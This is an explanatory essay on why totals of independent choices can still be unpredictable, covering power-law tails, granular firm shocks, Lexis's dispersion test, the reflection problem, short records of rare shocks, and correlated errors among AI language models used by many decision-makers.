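Even when everyone acts independently, a total can be unpredictable if a few members account for most of it. So far, each resident has usually made at most one call to the emergency line, but a faulty alarm system could place thousands.

Suppose each of the city's million members, people or machines, has an independent 0.383% chance of contacting the line on a given day. Among those who do, the share who place at least k calls is k^(−1.5), so 35% place at least two calls, 3% at least ten, and one in a million at least 10,000. On average, 3,828 members contact the line each day and place 2.61 calls each, so the expected total is still 10,000.

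The line now fails on about 0.38% of days, or once every nine months. When each person called at most once, the probability of failure on a given day was at most 10^(−1,700). Nothing else has changed, so there is still no shared cause and nobody reacts to anyone else.

### Power-law tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are common enough for a few of them to dominate a total. The standard example is a power law, in which

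Pr(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α

for every x above a smallest value x_min. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, so a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail.

The exponent also determines whether the mean and the variance are finite. If we divide the possible values into ranges, each starting at twice the value of the last, then from one range to the next the values double and their probability falls by a factor of 2^α. Each range's contribution to the mean therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1−α), and its contribution to the mean square by 2^(2−α). The contributions add up to a finite number only if they shrink, so the mean is finite only when α is above 1, and the variance only when α is above 2.

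With α = 1.5, as in the city, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so Chebyshev's inequality gives no useful bound. The Chernoff method doesn't give one either, because it uses the expected value of e^(λX), which is infinite for every positive λ when the tail is heavy. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) uses this property to define "heavy-tailed".

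The law of large numbers still holds for independent members with the same distribution if their mean is finite, but the average settles more slowly. Among n members, the largest value is typically about n^(1/α) times x_min, because about one member in n exceeds that level. When α is between 1 and 2, this one value is about as large as the typical error in the whole total. Dividing by n gives an error in the average proportional to

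n^(−(1 − 1/α))

For α = 1.5, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so a million observations reduce it by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 if the variance were finite. Reducing it by a factor of 1,000 takes a billion observations. For α = 1.25, a million observations reduce the error by a factor of only 16.

If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average does not converge as observations are added. With α = 0.5, taking ten times as many observations typically makes the average about ten times as large.

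### How many observations does an average need?

These rates describe very large samples. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, complains that statisticians rarely ask how large a sample must be before such limits become a good guide. He measures how quickly the average absolute error shrinks as observations accumulate. (He avoids the standard deviation because it may be infinite, and is unstable under a power law even when it is finite.)

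His results for samples of 100 show how many normally distributed observations, with the same average absolute deviation, would reduce the error as much:

| Tail exponent α | Normal observations worth as much as 100 from the power law |
|---|---|
| 4 | 58 |
| 3 | 47 |
| 2 | 26 |
| 1.5 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 6 |

A finite variance doesn't guarantee that a moderate-sized sample behaves normally. At α = 3, for example, the variance is finite, but more than half the value of the sample is lost.

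Taleb's most quoted figures are more extreme and seem too high. He writes that a power law with α = 3 needs 543 observations to match 30 from a normal distribution. That number comes from an approximation that is inconsistent with his own definition, under which fewer than 100 are enough. For the "80/20" rule, where a fifth of the members hold four-fifths of the total, he puts α at about 1.14 and says more than a billion observations are needed. The limiting rate alone gives about a million.

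Even a million observations is far more than anyone has for financial crises or wars. At α = 1.14, the largest 1 in 36,000 values contribute over a quarter of the mean. Someone with a thousand observations will probably have seen none of these values and will usually underestimate the mean, with no sign of a problem in the data.

### An extreme total usually has one extreme member

For a heavy-tailed total, the most likely route to an extreme value is a single extreme member. Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) states it for independent members with the same "subexponential" distribution, a class that includes power laws. At high thresholds, the probability that the total is large is about the same as the probability that its largest member is:

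Pr(S > x) ≈ Pr(largest member > x) ≈ n · Pr(X > x)

In the city, an overload requires about 10,000 calls more than expected. The probability that some member places that many is 3,828 · 10,000^(−1.5), or 0.38%. Two members could also produce the excess with 5,000 calls each, but the probability that two members do so on the same day is 0.006%.

Normal distributions behave in the opposite way. If two independent normal quantities are together six standard deviations above their means, an even split of three each is about 8,000 times as likely as one contributing all six.

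A finite variance does not rule out a single big jump. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) notes that the principle also covers some distributions whose tails fall faster than any power law. The next table varies the exponent in the city while keeping the expected total at 10,000 calls:

| Tail exponent α | Standard deviation of daily calls | Probability of 20,000 calls or more |
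|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | infinite | 0.38% |
| 2 | infinite | 0.006% |
| 2.5 | 170 | about 7 × 10^(−7) |
| 3 | 131 | about 8 × 10^(−9) |
| At most one call each | 99.5 | at most about 10^(−1,700) |

At α = 3, daily totals vary only slightly more than when nobody calls twice, so a planner who watched only the totals would see little reason for concern. A specification of one overload in a million days is met at α = 2.5 but missed by a factor of about 60 at α = 2. The planner would need to estimate the exponent α well, and the largest and rarest observations are the most informative for that estimate.

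The principle can fail when members depend on one another. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) gives the simplest case, two members whose values are always equal, so both are large whenever the total is. Similarly, the extreme total in the city with a blackout came from 300,000 people who each called once. An extreme total caused by one member needs a different remedy from one caused by many, since blocking one faulty alarm would not reduce the calls caused by a blackout.

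### Counting members by their shares

Sometimes the unequal sizes are known in advance, and only what each member does is uncertain. Let wᵢ be member i's share of the total, with all shares adding up to one. If the members vary independently and each has the same standard deviation σ relative to its size, the variance of the weighted average is

σ² · (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The effective number of members is one divided by the sum of their squared shares of the total. For n equal members, that sum is 1/n, so the effective number is n. If one firm produces half of a country's output and a million tiny firms produce the rest, the effective number is about four.

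Suppose instead that shares are proportional to 1/rank, so the second-largest member has half the share of the largest, the third-largest has a third of it, and so on. This pattern is called Zipf's law.

| Members | Share of the largest | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 16 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 58 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9% | 126 |
| 100,000,000 | 5.3% | 219 |

A million such members count as only 126 equal ones, and multiplying their number by 100 does not even double that figure.

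In contrast to the effective sample size of a correlated population, this number can safely replace n in a tail bound. For independent members who each contribute between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality for the weighted average is

Pr(average − expected value ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² · effective number)

With a million equal members, the probability that the average is at least ten percentage points above its expected value is at most e^(−20,000). The bound rises to 8% if members' shares of the total are proportional to 1/rank.

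### Can one firm move an economy?

Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, argues that independent shocks to individual firms don't cancel out across an economy, because firms are so unequal in size. Economists had long assumed that they do, and that recessions therefore need a cause common to the whole economy. In his simplest model, the standard deviation of a country's growth is σ · h, where σ is the standard deviation of one firm's growth and h is the square root of the sum of firms' squared shares of total output.

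Suppose an economy has a million equal firms whose growth rates vary independently, each with a standard deviation (σ) of 12% a year. The standard deviation of the economy's growth is σ times h, where h is the square root of the sum of the firms' squared shares of the total. With equal firms, h is 0.1%, so the economy's growth would have a standard deviation of only 0.012 percentage points a year. But the sizes of American firms roughly follow Zipf's law, so a few very large firms account for much of the total. When Gabaix simulated a million firms with sizes drawn at random from that distribution, the median h was 12%, which gives a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

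This argument requires large firms to be about as volatile as small ones. Gabaix gives the example of Walmart doubling its number of supermarkets. The new shops share Walmart's management and strategy, so a bad decision affects them all. If each shop did well or badly independently of the others, the larger company would be less volatile in percentage terms.

He measured h at 5.3% for the US economy in 2008, using sales as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). At that value, productivity varies by about 0.6 percentage points. He multiplies this by 2.6 to allow for changes in labour and capital, which gives a variation in GDP of 1.7 points, close to the observed figure. The multiplier is an average of three theoretical values between 1.5 and 4.5, so this match is not a precise test.

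His more direct test uses annual data on the 100 largest American firms outside oil, energy and finance. For each firm, he took the growth in sales per employee, subtracted the average for the group, and multiplied the difference by the firm's sales relative to GDP. The sum over all 100 firms statistically explains about a third of the variation in the growth of GDP per person between 1952 and 2008.

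In 1970, for example, workers at General Motors went on strike for ten weeks. The company's sales had been 2.47% of GDP, and its productivity growth was about 20 percentage points below that of comparable firms, so the strike directly reduced GDP by about 0.5%. Gabaix attributes about half of that year's shortfall in growth to the strike, after allowing for its effects on other firms.

However, large firms may move together because of a common cause, which is hard to rule out. Gabaix reports that the correlation between the top firms' growth in sales per employee was only 0.023. Yet even that correlation among 100 equal firms would reduce their effective number to 31, and the common component would account for about two-thirds of the variance of their average. Subtracting the average removes a shock that affects all firms equally, but not one that affects large firms more. Gabaix calls his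 results provisional.

Later studies mostly find a smaller or less consistent effect. Yeh used data on all US employers in *Revisiting the Origins of Business Cycles With the Size-Variance Relationship* (2025) and found that large firms are considerably less volatile than small ones. When this difference is taken into account, shocks to individual firms explain 15% of US economic fluctuations. Yeh calls that figure a lower bound in the 2025 article but called it a maximum in an earlier summary, *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?* (2021).

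Concentration alone does not predict where shocks to individual firms matter. Lin and Pérez (2025), in *Do Firm-Level Shocks Generate Aggregate Fluctuations?*, found a significant effect in only three of six countries. The contribution of individual firms was negligible in the other three, Britain, France and Canada, even though firm sizes there were more unequal. But *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, a study of French firms from 1990 to 2007, found that firm-specific shocks mattered about as much as common ones for the variation in total sales.

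Some of the apparent effect of individual firms comes from their different reactions to the same event. In *From Macro to Micro*, Carlucio (2023) found in monthly exports from 1994 to 2020 that larger exporters react more strongly to common shocks. These unequal reactions account for 60% of what Gabaix's measure of individual firms' effects contributes to the variation in export growth. A planner who treated large exporters as independent would therefore underestimate how often they do badly together.

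### When everyone has the same supplier

A member can also matter more than its size suggests if many others depend on it. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) models an economy as a network of sectors that buy from one another. In the extreme case, one sector supplies all the others, so its shocks reach the whole economy and do not average out as more sectors are added.

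The average settles slowly only when some sectors are far more important as suppliers than others. A sector can be important indirectly, by supplying the main suppliers. Having few connections doesn't by itself slow the averaging; if the sectors form a ring, each supplying only the next, shocks still average out at the usual rate of 1/√n, provided that purchased inputs don't play too large a part in production.

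In US data, Acemoglu and colleagues found that sectors' indirect importance roughly follows a power law with exponent 1.18. If the same pattern holds at finer levels of detail, the economy's volatility shrinks no faster than n^(−0.15) as the number of sectors, n, grows. In their example of 2,295 sectors, each with a standard deviation of 5.8%, the usual rate of n^(−0.5) gives an overall volatility of 0.1%. The slower rate gives 1.8%, close to the real figure of about 2%.

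They describe this calculation as only suggestive. The theory gives a rate of decline but not the starting level, and the calculation simply uses one sector's volatility for that level. The official tables for 2002, which divide the economy into 417 sectors, are firmer evidence. Influence on total output is as concentrated among those sectors as it would be among 113 equal ones.

### Wars and quiet periods

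Heavy tails make it hard to tell whether a harm has become less common. Since 1945 there have been few very large wars between states, and some scholars see this "long peace" as a lasting change. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested that claim in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*. From data on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, he estimated how often wars begin and how deadly they are, then simulated histories in which neither distribution changed.

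Periods as peaceful as the decades since 1945, or as violent as the 30 years before, were not unusual in these simulations. Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

It takes a long time to tell whether rare, very large events have become less frequent. Suppose a war on the scale of the Second World War begins on average once a century, at random times. The probability of none in 80 years is 45%, and it falls below 5% only after about 300 years. If the rate had halved, the probability of none in 80 years would be 67%. Eighty years without such a war is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower rate as under the old one.

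Nuclear weapons, trade or democracy may have reduced the risk of war, and Clauset's result does not rule this out. The record of quiet years provides little evidence for or against such a reduction, so the evidence has to come from studying how these factors affect decisions to go to war.

### Does a ceiling solve the problem?

Real harms are bounded. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, and a telephone network can carry only so many calls. Any finite limit makes the variance finite, so the law of large numbers applies at its usual rate of 1/√n. However, the amount of data required depends on how high the limit is.

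Clauset's estimate for large wars corresponds to an exponent α of about 0.5, which would make the average death toll infinite if there were no upper limit. Suppose that each such war kills at least 8,000 people and that no war can kill more than 8 billion. The average is then about 16 million deaths per war. But estimating it from past wars with a standard error of 10% would take about 33,000 wars. At one war a year, that would require as many years of records, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout.

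The average also depends on the assumed ceiling. In this example, wars that kill more than a billion people contribute over 80% of the average, and no such war has ever happened. Lowering the ceiling to 2 billion would halve the average without contradicting any past observation. The power law itself may not extend that far, and we can't tell from the record whether it does.

A low ceiling is much more useful. Suppose the emergency line blocks each member after 100 calls in a day. With α = 1.5, the standard deviation of the daily total is then about 365 calls. Hoeffding's inequality still gives a bound of only 0.98, because it allows for every member reaching the limit. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. If V is the variance of the total and c is the most by which any member can exceed its expected value, then for independent members

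Pr(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2V + 2ct/3))

With c = 100 and t = 10,000, the probability of an overload is below 10^(−46). The planner can enforce this limit without waiting for more data, but the bound still assumes that members call independently.

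## Can past data show that choices are close to independent?

Past totals can show that people's choices are not independent, but they can rarely establish enough independence to justify the tiny overload probabilities calculated for the emergency line, because a rare shock may not have happened yet. If totals vary more than independence would predict, we can't tell from the extra variation alone whether people influenced one another or responded to the same surroundings.

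### Quetelet's regular crimes

The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet studied French court records from 1826 to 1831 and found that the same crimes recurred every year with almost the same frequency. In an 1835 passage reproduced in MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*, he calls crime a tribute that people pay more regularly than their taxes. He thought one could predict the number of murderers and forgers almost as well as the number of births and deaths. Suicides seemed similarly regular to him.

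Quetelet concluded that society prepares crimes and that the criminal is, in a sense, only its instrument. He distinguished constant causes, such as age, sex and education, from accidental ones, whose effects average out across many people. The translator's introduction to Quetelet's *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1984) suggests that he would have counted free will among the accidental causes. Nekrasov later took the same kind of statistical stability as evidence that people act freely.

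Both men needed to compare the stability of the figures with what independent choices would produce. Quetelet judged this largely by eye, but a series can look steady while varying far more than it would if the choices were independent.

### Lexis's test

In the 1870s the German economist Wilhelm Lexis proposed a numerical test. It compares the observed variance of a total with the variance that n independent people would produce if each had the same constant probability p:

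Lexis ratio = observed variance / [np(1 − p)]

Lexis compared standard deviations, which gives the square root of this ratio. A series is traditionally called "subnormal" if the ratio is below one and "supernormal" if it is above one (Weisstein, *Lexis Ratio*).

If p stays the same over the whole record, the expected ratio is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between two people. This is the same factor as Kish's design effect. It makes the test very sensitive in a large population. In the city of a million, a correlation of only 0.00001 gives a ratio of 11. Calabrese describes the same pattern for equally correlated trials, where positive correlation makes the series supernormal and negative correlation makes it subnormal. The encyclopedia article *Lexis, Wilhelm* explains that a supernormal series arises when each sample comes from a population with its own probability, which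 is the common-shock model with a new value of Q for each day or year.

Quetelet's own subject provides a small example. These are the numbers of people tried in the French criminal courts:

| Year | Accused of crimes against persons | Accused of crimes against property |
|---|---|---|
| 1826 | 1,907 | 5,081 |
| 1827 | 1,911 | 5,018 |
| 1828 | 1,844 | 5,552 |
| 1829 | 1,791 | 5,582 |

For crimes against persons, the average yearly count is about 1,863. The four deviations from it are roughly 44, 48, −19 and −72, and their squares add up to about 9,785. Dividing by three, one less than the number of years, gives a variance of 3,262. Because so few people were tried, np(1 − p) almost equals the average count, so the ratio is 3,262 / 1,863, or about 1.8. Independent choices would give a ratio at least that high in about 15% of four-year records.

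For property crimes the ratio is 17, which independent choices would produce less than once in a billion such records. These figures also look steady, with a standard deviation under 6% of the average, but under independence it would be only 1.4%. Most of the excess comes from an 11% rise in 1828, and the totals don't show whether the cause was hardship, imitation among thieves or a change in how the courts worked.

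Lexis found that the sex ratio at birth passed his test, but almost every other social series he examined varied too much. The newborns in Chebyshev's thesis were therefore an unusually favourable example.

The test is much weaker when events are rare. If the underlying probability varies from one observation to the next with a standard deviation of v, as a fraction of its average, the expected ratio is about

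1 + (average count) · v²

In 1898 Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz published figures on Prussian soldiers killed by horse kicks. A well-known subset covers ten army corps over 20 years and records 122 deaths. The mean was 0.61 deaths per corps per year and the variance was also 0.61, so the ratio of variance to mean was almost exactly one. But if the danger had varied by 20%, the expected ratio would have been only 1.02. That difference is too small to detect, because chance alone moves a ratio based on 200 observations by about 0.1. The same 20% variation in daily calls to the emergency line would give a ratio of about 400.

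The statistician Chuprov later rejected Lexis's test, according to *Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz. The theory of population* (Sheynin, 2019). Even with unlimited data, a ratio of one does not establish independence. For example, the city with rare surges to 20,001 calls also has a long-run ratio of exactly one.

### Why do crime rates differ so much between cities?

Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (1996), in *Crime and Social Interactions*, made the same comparison across 658 American cities, using 1985 crime rates. They took the gap between each city's crime rate and the national rate, squared it and multiplied it by the city's population. If everyone independently had the same probability p of committing a crime, the result would average p(1 − p). For serious crimes, the average was 1,314 times as large.

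To turn such a ratio into a measure of social influence, Glaeser and colleagues imagine residents in a row. A share π of them decide for themselves, and everyone else copies the person before. This is Markov's chain with δ = 1 − π, so the variance exceeds the variance under independence by the factor

(1 + δ)/(1 − δ) = (2 − π)/π

People who act alike because they copy form runs with an average length of 1/π. The estimated factor of 441 for larceny (theft without force or break-in) therefore corresponds to groups of about 221 people.

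Cities' crime rates also differ for reasons other than copying. Glaeser and colleagues first predicted each city's crime rate from its population, region, schooling, poverty, unemployment, policing and other characteristics, which explained only about 25–30% of the variation. They then used city size to estimate the effect of unobserved differences. If people copy only their neighbours, the squared gap between a city's actual and predicted crime rates, multiplied by its population, should be about the same in large and small cities. If unobserved differences give cities different underlying crime rates, that quantity should grow in proportion to population.

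In a separate analysis for 1986, they also used each city's crime rate from 1985 to make the prediction:

| Crime | Raw ratio, 1985 | After allowing for differences between cities, 1985 | Also using the previous year's rate, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larceny | 744 | 441 | 143 |
| Car theft | 651 | 382 | 118 |
| Burglary | 424 | 236 | 64 |
| Robbery | 409 | 155 | 52 |
| Assault | 269 | 224 | 58 |
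| Arson | 46 | 33 | 12 |
| Rape | 27 | 15 | 4.4 |
| Murder | 10 | 4.5 | 2.6 |

The last column is the most relevant to a planner, who already knows that some cities have more crime than others and wants to know how far next year's total may stray from the expected one. Glaeser and colleagues think that these figures understate social influence, because many people who committed crimes in 1985 did so again in 1986. As a guide to forecasting, however, they still rule out independence for most crimes. (The larceny figure for 1986 is imprecise, with a standard error of about 100.)

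Murder has the lowest ratio, even though murder rates varied more than twice as much between cities, relative to their average, as larceny rates did. Murders are so rare that even large relative differences produce little excess variance, as with the horse kicks.

Repeat offenders also raise the ratio, even when nobody influences anyone else. Someone who steals ten times adds ten crimes to the total but makes fewer independent decisions than ten thieves who each steal once. If each offender commits 6.4 serious crimes, a figure from a survey of prisoners, the estimate for serious crime falls from 755 to 112. It falls to about 5 if each offender commits 141 crimes, a figure based on another survey, but Glaeser and colleagues consider 141 implausible.

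Glaeser and colleagues also tried the method on outcomes where they expected little or no influence. For suicides in 101 cities, the ratio was 1.0 after adjustment, so the suicides in Quetelet's data may have been closer to independent than the thefts. But the ratio was about 30 for deaths from heart disease, with a wide margin of error, and 59 for the share of residents who are female, even though people do not copy their neighbours' sex. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that these two ratios are high because certain kinds of people move to certain cities. If so, a ratio of several dozen is weak evidence of influence, and only the ratios for theft are well above that level.

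Migration is less likely to explain those, because many thieves are too young to have chosen where they live. Among the crimes in the table other than arson, those with a larger share of arrested people aged 18 or under tended to have higher ratios, though there are only seven such crimes. Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that a reader who rejects their assumptions should treat their index as a mixture of social influence and unobserved differences between cities.

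### The reflection problem

Sometimes no amount of data on behaviour can separate that mixture. The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem, comparing it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics or people could not tell from the movements alone whether the person was moving the image or the image was moving the person.

Suppose that within any district of the city, each additional chronic illness a person has goes with 0.5 more emergency calls a year. Across districts, each additional illness *on average* goes with one more call per person. Let y be a person's expected calls and z their number of illnesses, and let ȳ and z̄ be the district averages. Here are two explanations:

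- People influence one another, so y = 0.5z + 0.5ȳ. Averaging over the district gives ȳ = 0.5z̄ + 0.5ȳ, and therefore ȳ = z̄.
- People ignore one another, but districts with more illness also have worse clinics, so y = 0.5z + 0.5z̄. Averaging again gives ȳ = z̄.

Substituting ȳ = z̄ into the formula for influence gives the formula for clinics. The two explanations predict the same number of calls for every person in every district, so we could not tell them apart even with a perfect record of calls and illnesses. A third possibility is that people in these districts are alike in some unrecorded way, such as more of them living alone.

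*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) proves general versions of this result. It also shows that a researcher who doesn't know which groups people pay attention to cannot identify those groups from people's behaviour. *The Social Multiplier* (Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, 2002) warns against inferring individual behaviour from aggregate data when people influence one another. In the example, the effect of illness looks twice as strong between districts as between individuals, but clinics could cause that doubling as easily as influence could.

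The explanations lead to different predictions when something changes. Suppose an AI health assistant answers minor questions, so that each illness directly leads to 0.4 calls instead of 0.5. The district average falls by 20%, to 0.8z̄, if people influence one another, because each avoided call prevents further calls, but by only 10%, to 0.9z̄, if clinics are the cause. Manski makes the same point about an educational reform that changes how much pupils benefit from what they already know.

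An AI system could also change how strongly people influence one another. Suppose a neighbourhood app tells residents about other people's emergencies and adds 0.25ȳ to each person's expected calls. Calls then double if the strength of influence was already 0.5, but rise by only a third if it was zero. A planner who had fitted either formula to past data could not have told from the fit which increase to expect.

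Experiments can help because researchers control what each person sees, as Salganik and colleagues did with their eight music worlds. Ludwig and Kling (2007) used an experiment that helped randomly chosen families move to other neighbourhoods, and found no evidence that living near more crime made people more likely to be arrested. This shows that excess variance is not enough to establish contagion, but it does not refute Glaeser and colleagues, because moving house changes much more than a person's neighbours.

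The structure of a social network can also make influence measurable. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin showed that this is possible when some people don't know all of their friends' friends, because the characteristics of those strangers can then affect them only through the friend in between. However, researchers must first account for shared surroundings and know who is connected to whom. Researchers can also try to infer influence from who acts first, but Manski points out that they rarely have evidence for the delay they assume between one person's action and another's response.

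### What a quiet record can rule out

In the city with a blackout on one day in 1,000, the long-run Lexis ratio is over 8,000. But the probability that 500 independent days contain no blackout is

(1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 0.61

Without a blackout in the record, the expected ratio is only one.

How long a clean record would a planner need? Let r be the daily probability of a shock. The probability of n days without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the planner needs a record so long that a rate of r or more would leave it clean at most 5% of the time:

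(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r). The numerator is about −3.0, and for small r the denominator is about −r, so n must be at least about 3/r. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Daily rate to rule out | Clean days needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 8.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 82 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 8,200 |

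No emergency line's record could be enough on its own to show that the line meets a specification of one overload in a million days. If a single shock occurs, the planner needs a record of about 4,700 days to claim a rate below one in 1,000, which is longer than if no shock had occurred.

The 95% is not the probability that the rate is low. Suppose a planner initially considers rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 equally likely. After 500 clean days, the probability of the higher rate should fall only from 50% to 39%, and after 3,000 it should be about 6%.

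The rule also requires independent days. If blackouts last ten days each but cover one day in 1,000 overall, a new one starts about once in 10,000 days, and the planner needs roughly 30,000 days without a blackout. Records from other cities may not be independent either. A hundred cities provide 3,000 days of records in a month, but if they share a power grid, those records cover only one month of possible grid failures.

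### When the old record stops applying

Quetelet expected the same effects only as long as the causes stayed the same. He found this comforting because it meant that better institutions and education could reduce crime. It also means that records of past choices become much less useful to planners when people's tools or sources of information change.

In June 2023, for example, British police chiefs blamed a record number of emergency calls partly on an Android update that let people call for help by pressing a phone's power button five times. Many people did so by accident. The update reached many phones at about the same time, and even years of earlier records could not have shown how often phones would make such calls.

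Dropping old records avoids this problem but leaves fewer days to learn from. A record of 3,000 clean days ending in early October 2026 would begin in July 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only about 1,400 of those days came after the release, and on their own they could rule out only shock rates above about one in 470. Even that limit assumes people used the same tools throughout, but OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times since its release.

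## Does relying on the same AI models make choices more correlated?

Relying on the same AI models can make choices more correlated, but the evidence for correlation is much stronger in the models' answers than in their users' choices. Different language models often give the same wrong answers, and copies of one model do so even more often. Whether users make the same mistakes depends on how much they rely on those answers, and researchers have studied this much less.

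Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make similar mistakes. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field if they all grow the same variety.

Suppose 60,000 of the city's residents ask an AI assistant each day whether a symptom needs an emergency call. On one day in 1,000 an assistant wrongly tells its users to call, and 20% of them do. If everyone uses the same assistant, 12,000 extra calls arrive on top of the usual 10,000, and the line fails. If the residents divide equally among three assistants, the line fails only when all three err on the same day. With independent errors, that happens on one day in a billion. But if the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.77, it happens at least once in 1,850 days. (When one assistant errs, each of the others then errs with probability 77%, so both do with probability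 at least 54%.)

The line survives even if all three assistants are wrong at the same time, as long as only 10% of users follow the advice. A planner therefore needs to know how similar the models' errors are and how people respond to them.

### A more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

The traditional worry about monoculture is that an unexpected shock could make a shared model fail everywhere at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can also do harm in normal conditions. In their model, two firms hire one applicant each. The firms choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm can make its own ranking or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

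Suppose there are three applicants, and only one is excellent. A firm's own ranking puts that person first with probability 60%, and the algorithm does so with probability 70%. Otherwise the excellent applicant is equally likely to come second or third. A firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant is then:

| | The other firm uses its own ranking | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
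| Uses its own ranking | 44% | 40.5% |
| Uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whether or not the other firm uses it. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%. If the algorithm ranks the excellent applicant last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second independent ranking would give the applicant another chance.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two general conditions on the rankings, there is always a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. But a much more accurate algorithm does not, and in the example the firms gain from sharing it once it ranks the excellent applicant first more than 76% of the time. The loss can also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave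 risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Firms might hope to avoid monoculture by buying models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are. The study used only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models often agree by both being right.

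On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

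Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

They then simulated firms that use language models to screen real CVs and interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview, which is roughly the share expected if only five or six firms ranked applicants independently. Some of this agreement may be justified, since some applicants are unsuitable for the job.

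In a simulated market where each firm could hire one person, firms did best when they used the latest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

Forecasting provides another test, because forecasts can be checked against outcomes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. The average is 0.77, which makes the three forecasts equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones under the formula for effective sample size.

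But these correlations overstate how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses by each picking a probability of heads at random between 30% and 70%. Their forecasts are independent, but their errors have a correlation of about 0.95, because both forecasts are too low when the coin lands heads and too high when it lands tails. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research. A better comparison would apply the same measure to people and models on the same questions.

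All three models overestimated the probability that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

Spiro also warns that the models may have seen some of the answers. The models dated from around 2025, and some questions had resolved as early as 2019. As a check, he removed 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and correct, and the average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter cannot catch leaks that made only one or two models confident. Leaked answers would make the models look more accurate than they are, yet their forecasts were still much less accurate than the Metaculus community's.

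### Shared errors or hard questions?

Models can also fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. Suppose two models each answer 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, and their errors are independent within each group. If half the questions are hard, each model is right 60% of the time. If their errors were also independent across the whole set, both would be right or both would be wrong on 52% of questions. This actually happens on 70% of questions, and the errors have a correlation of 0.375. Difficulty plays the same role here as the blackout in the common-shock model.

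The same problem affects the choice between wrong answers. If one of three wrong answers is tempting and accounts for 70% of mistakes, while the others account for 15% each, two unconnected models that both err will choose the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that claims of excess agreement depend on how much one expects independent models to agree. They reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty as well as each language model's ability. On the Helm data, most of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

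However, a baseline can also hide real correlation. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible one can describe any pattern of agreement as independent choices. The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, which make predictions by combining many decision trees, and first compared them only with one another. The forests seemed almost uncorrelated, because any question that most of them got wrong looked hard. Adding other types of model, which got some of those questions right, revealed the forests' shared errors.

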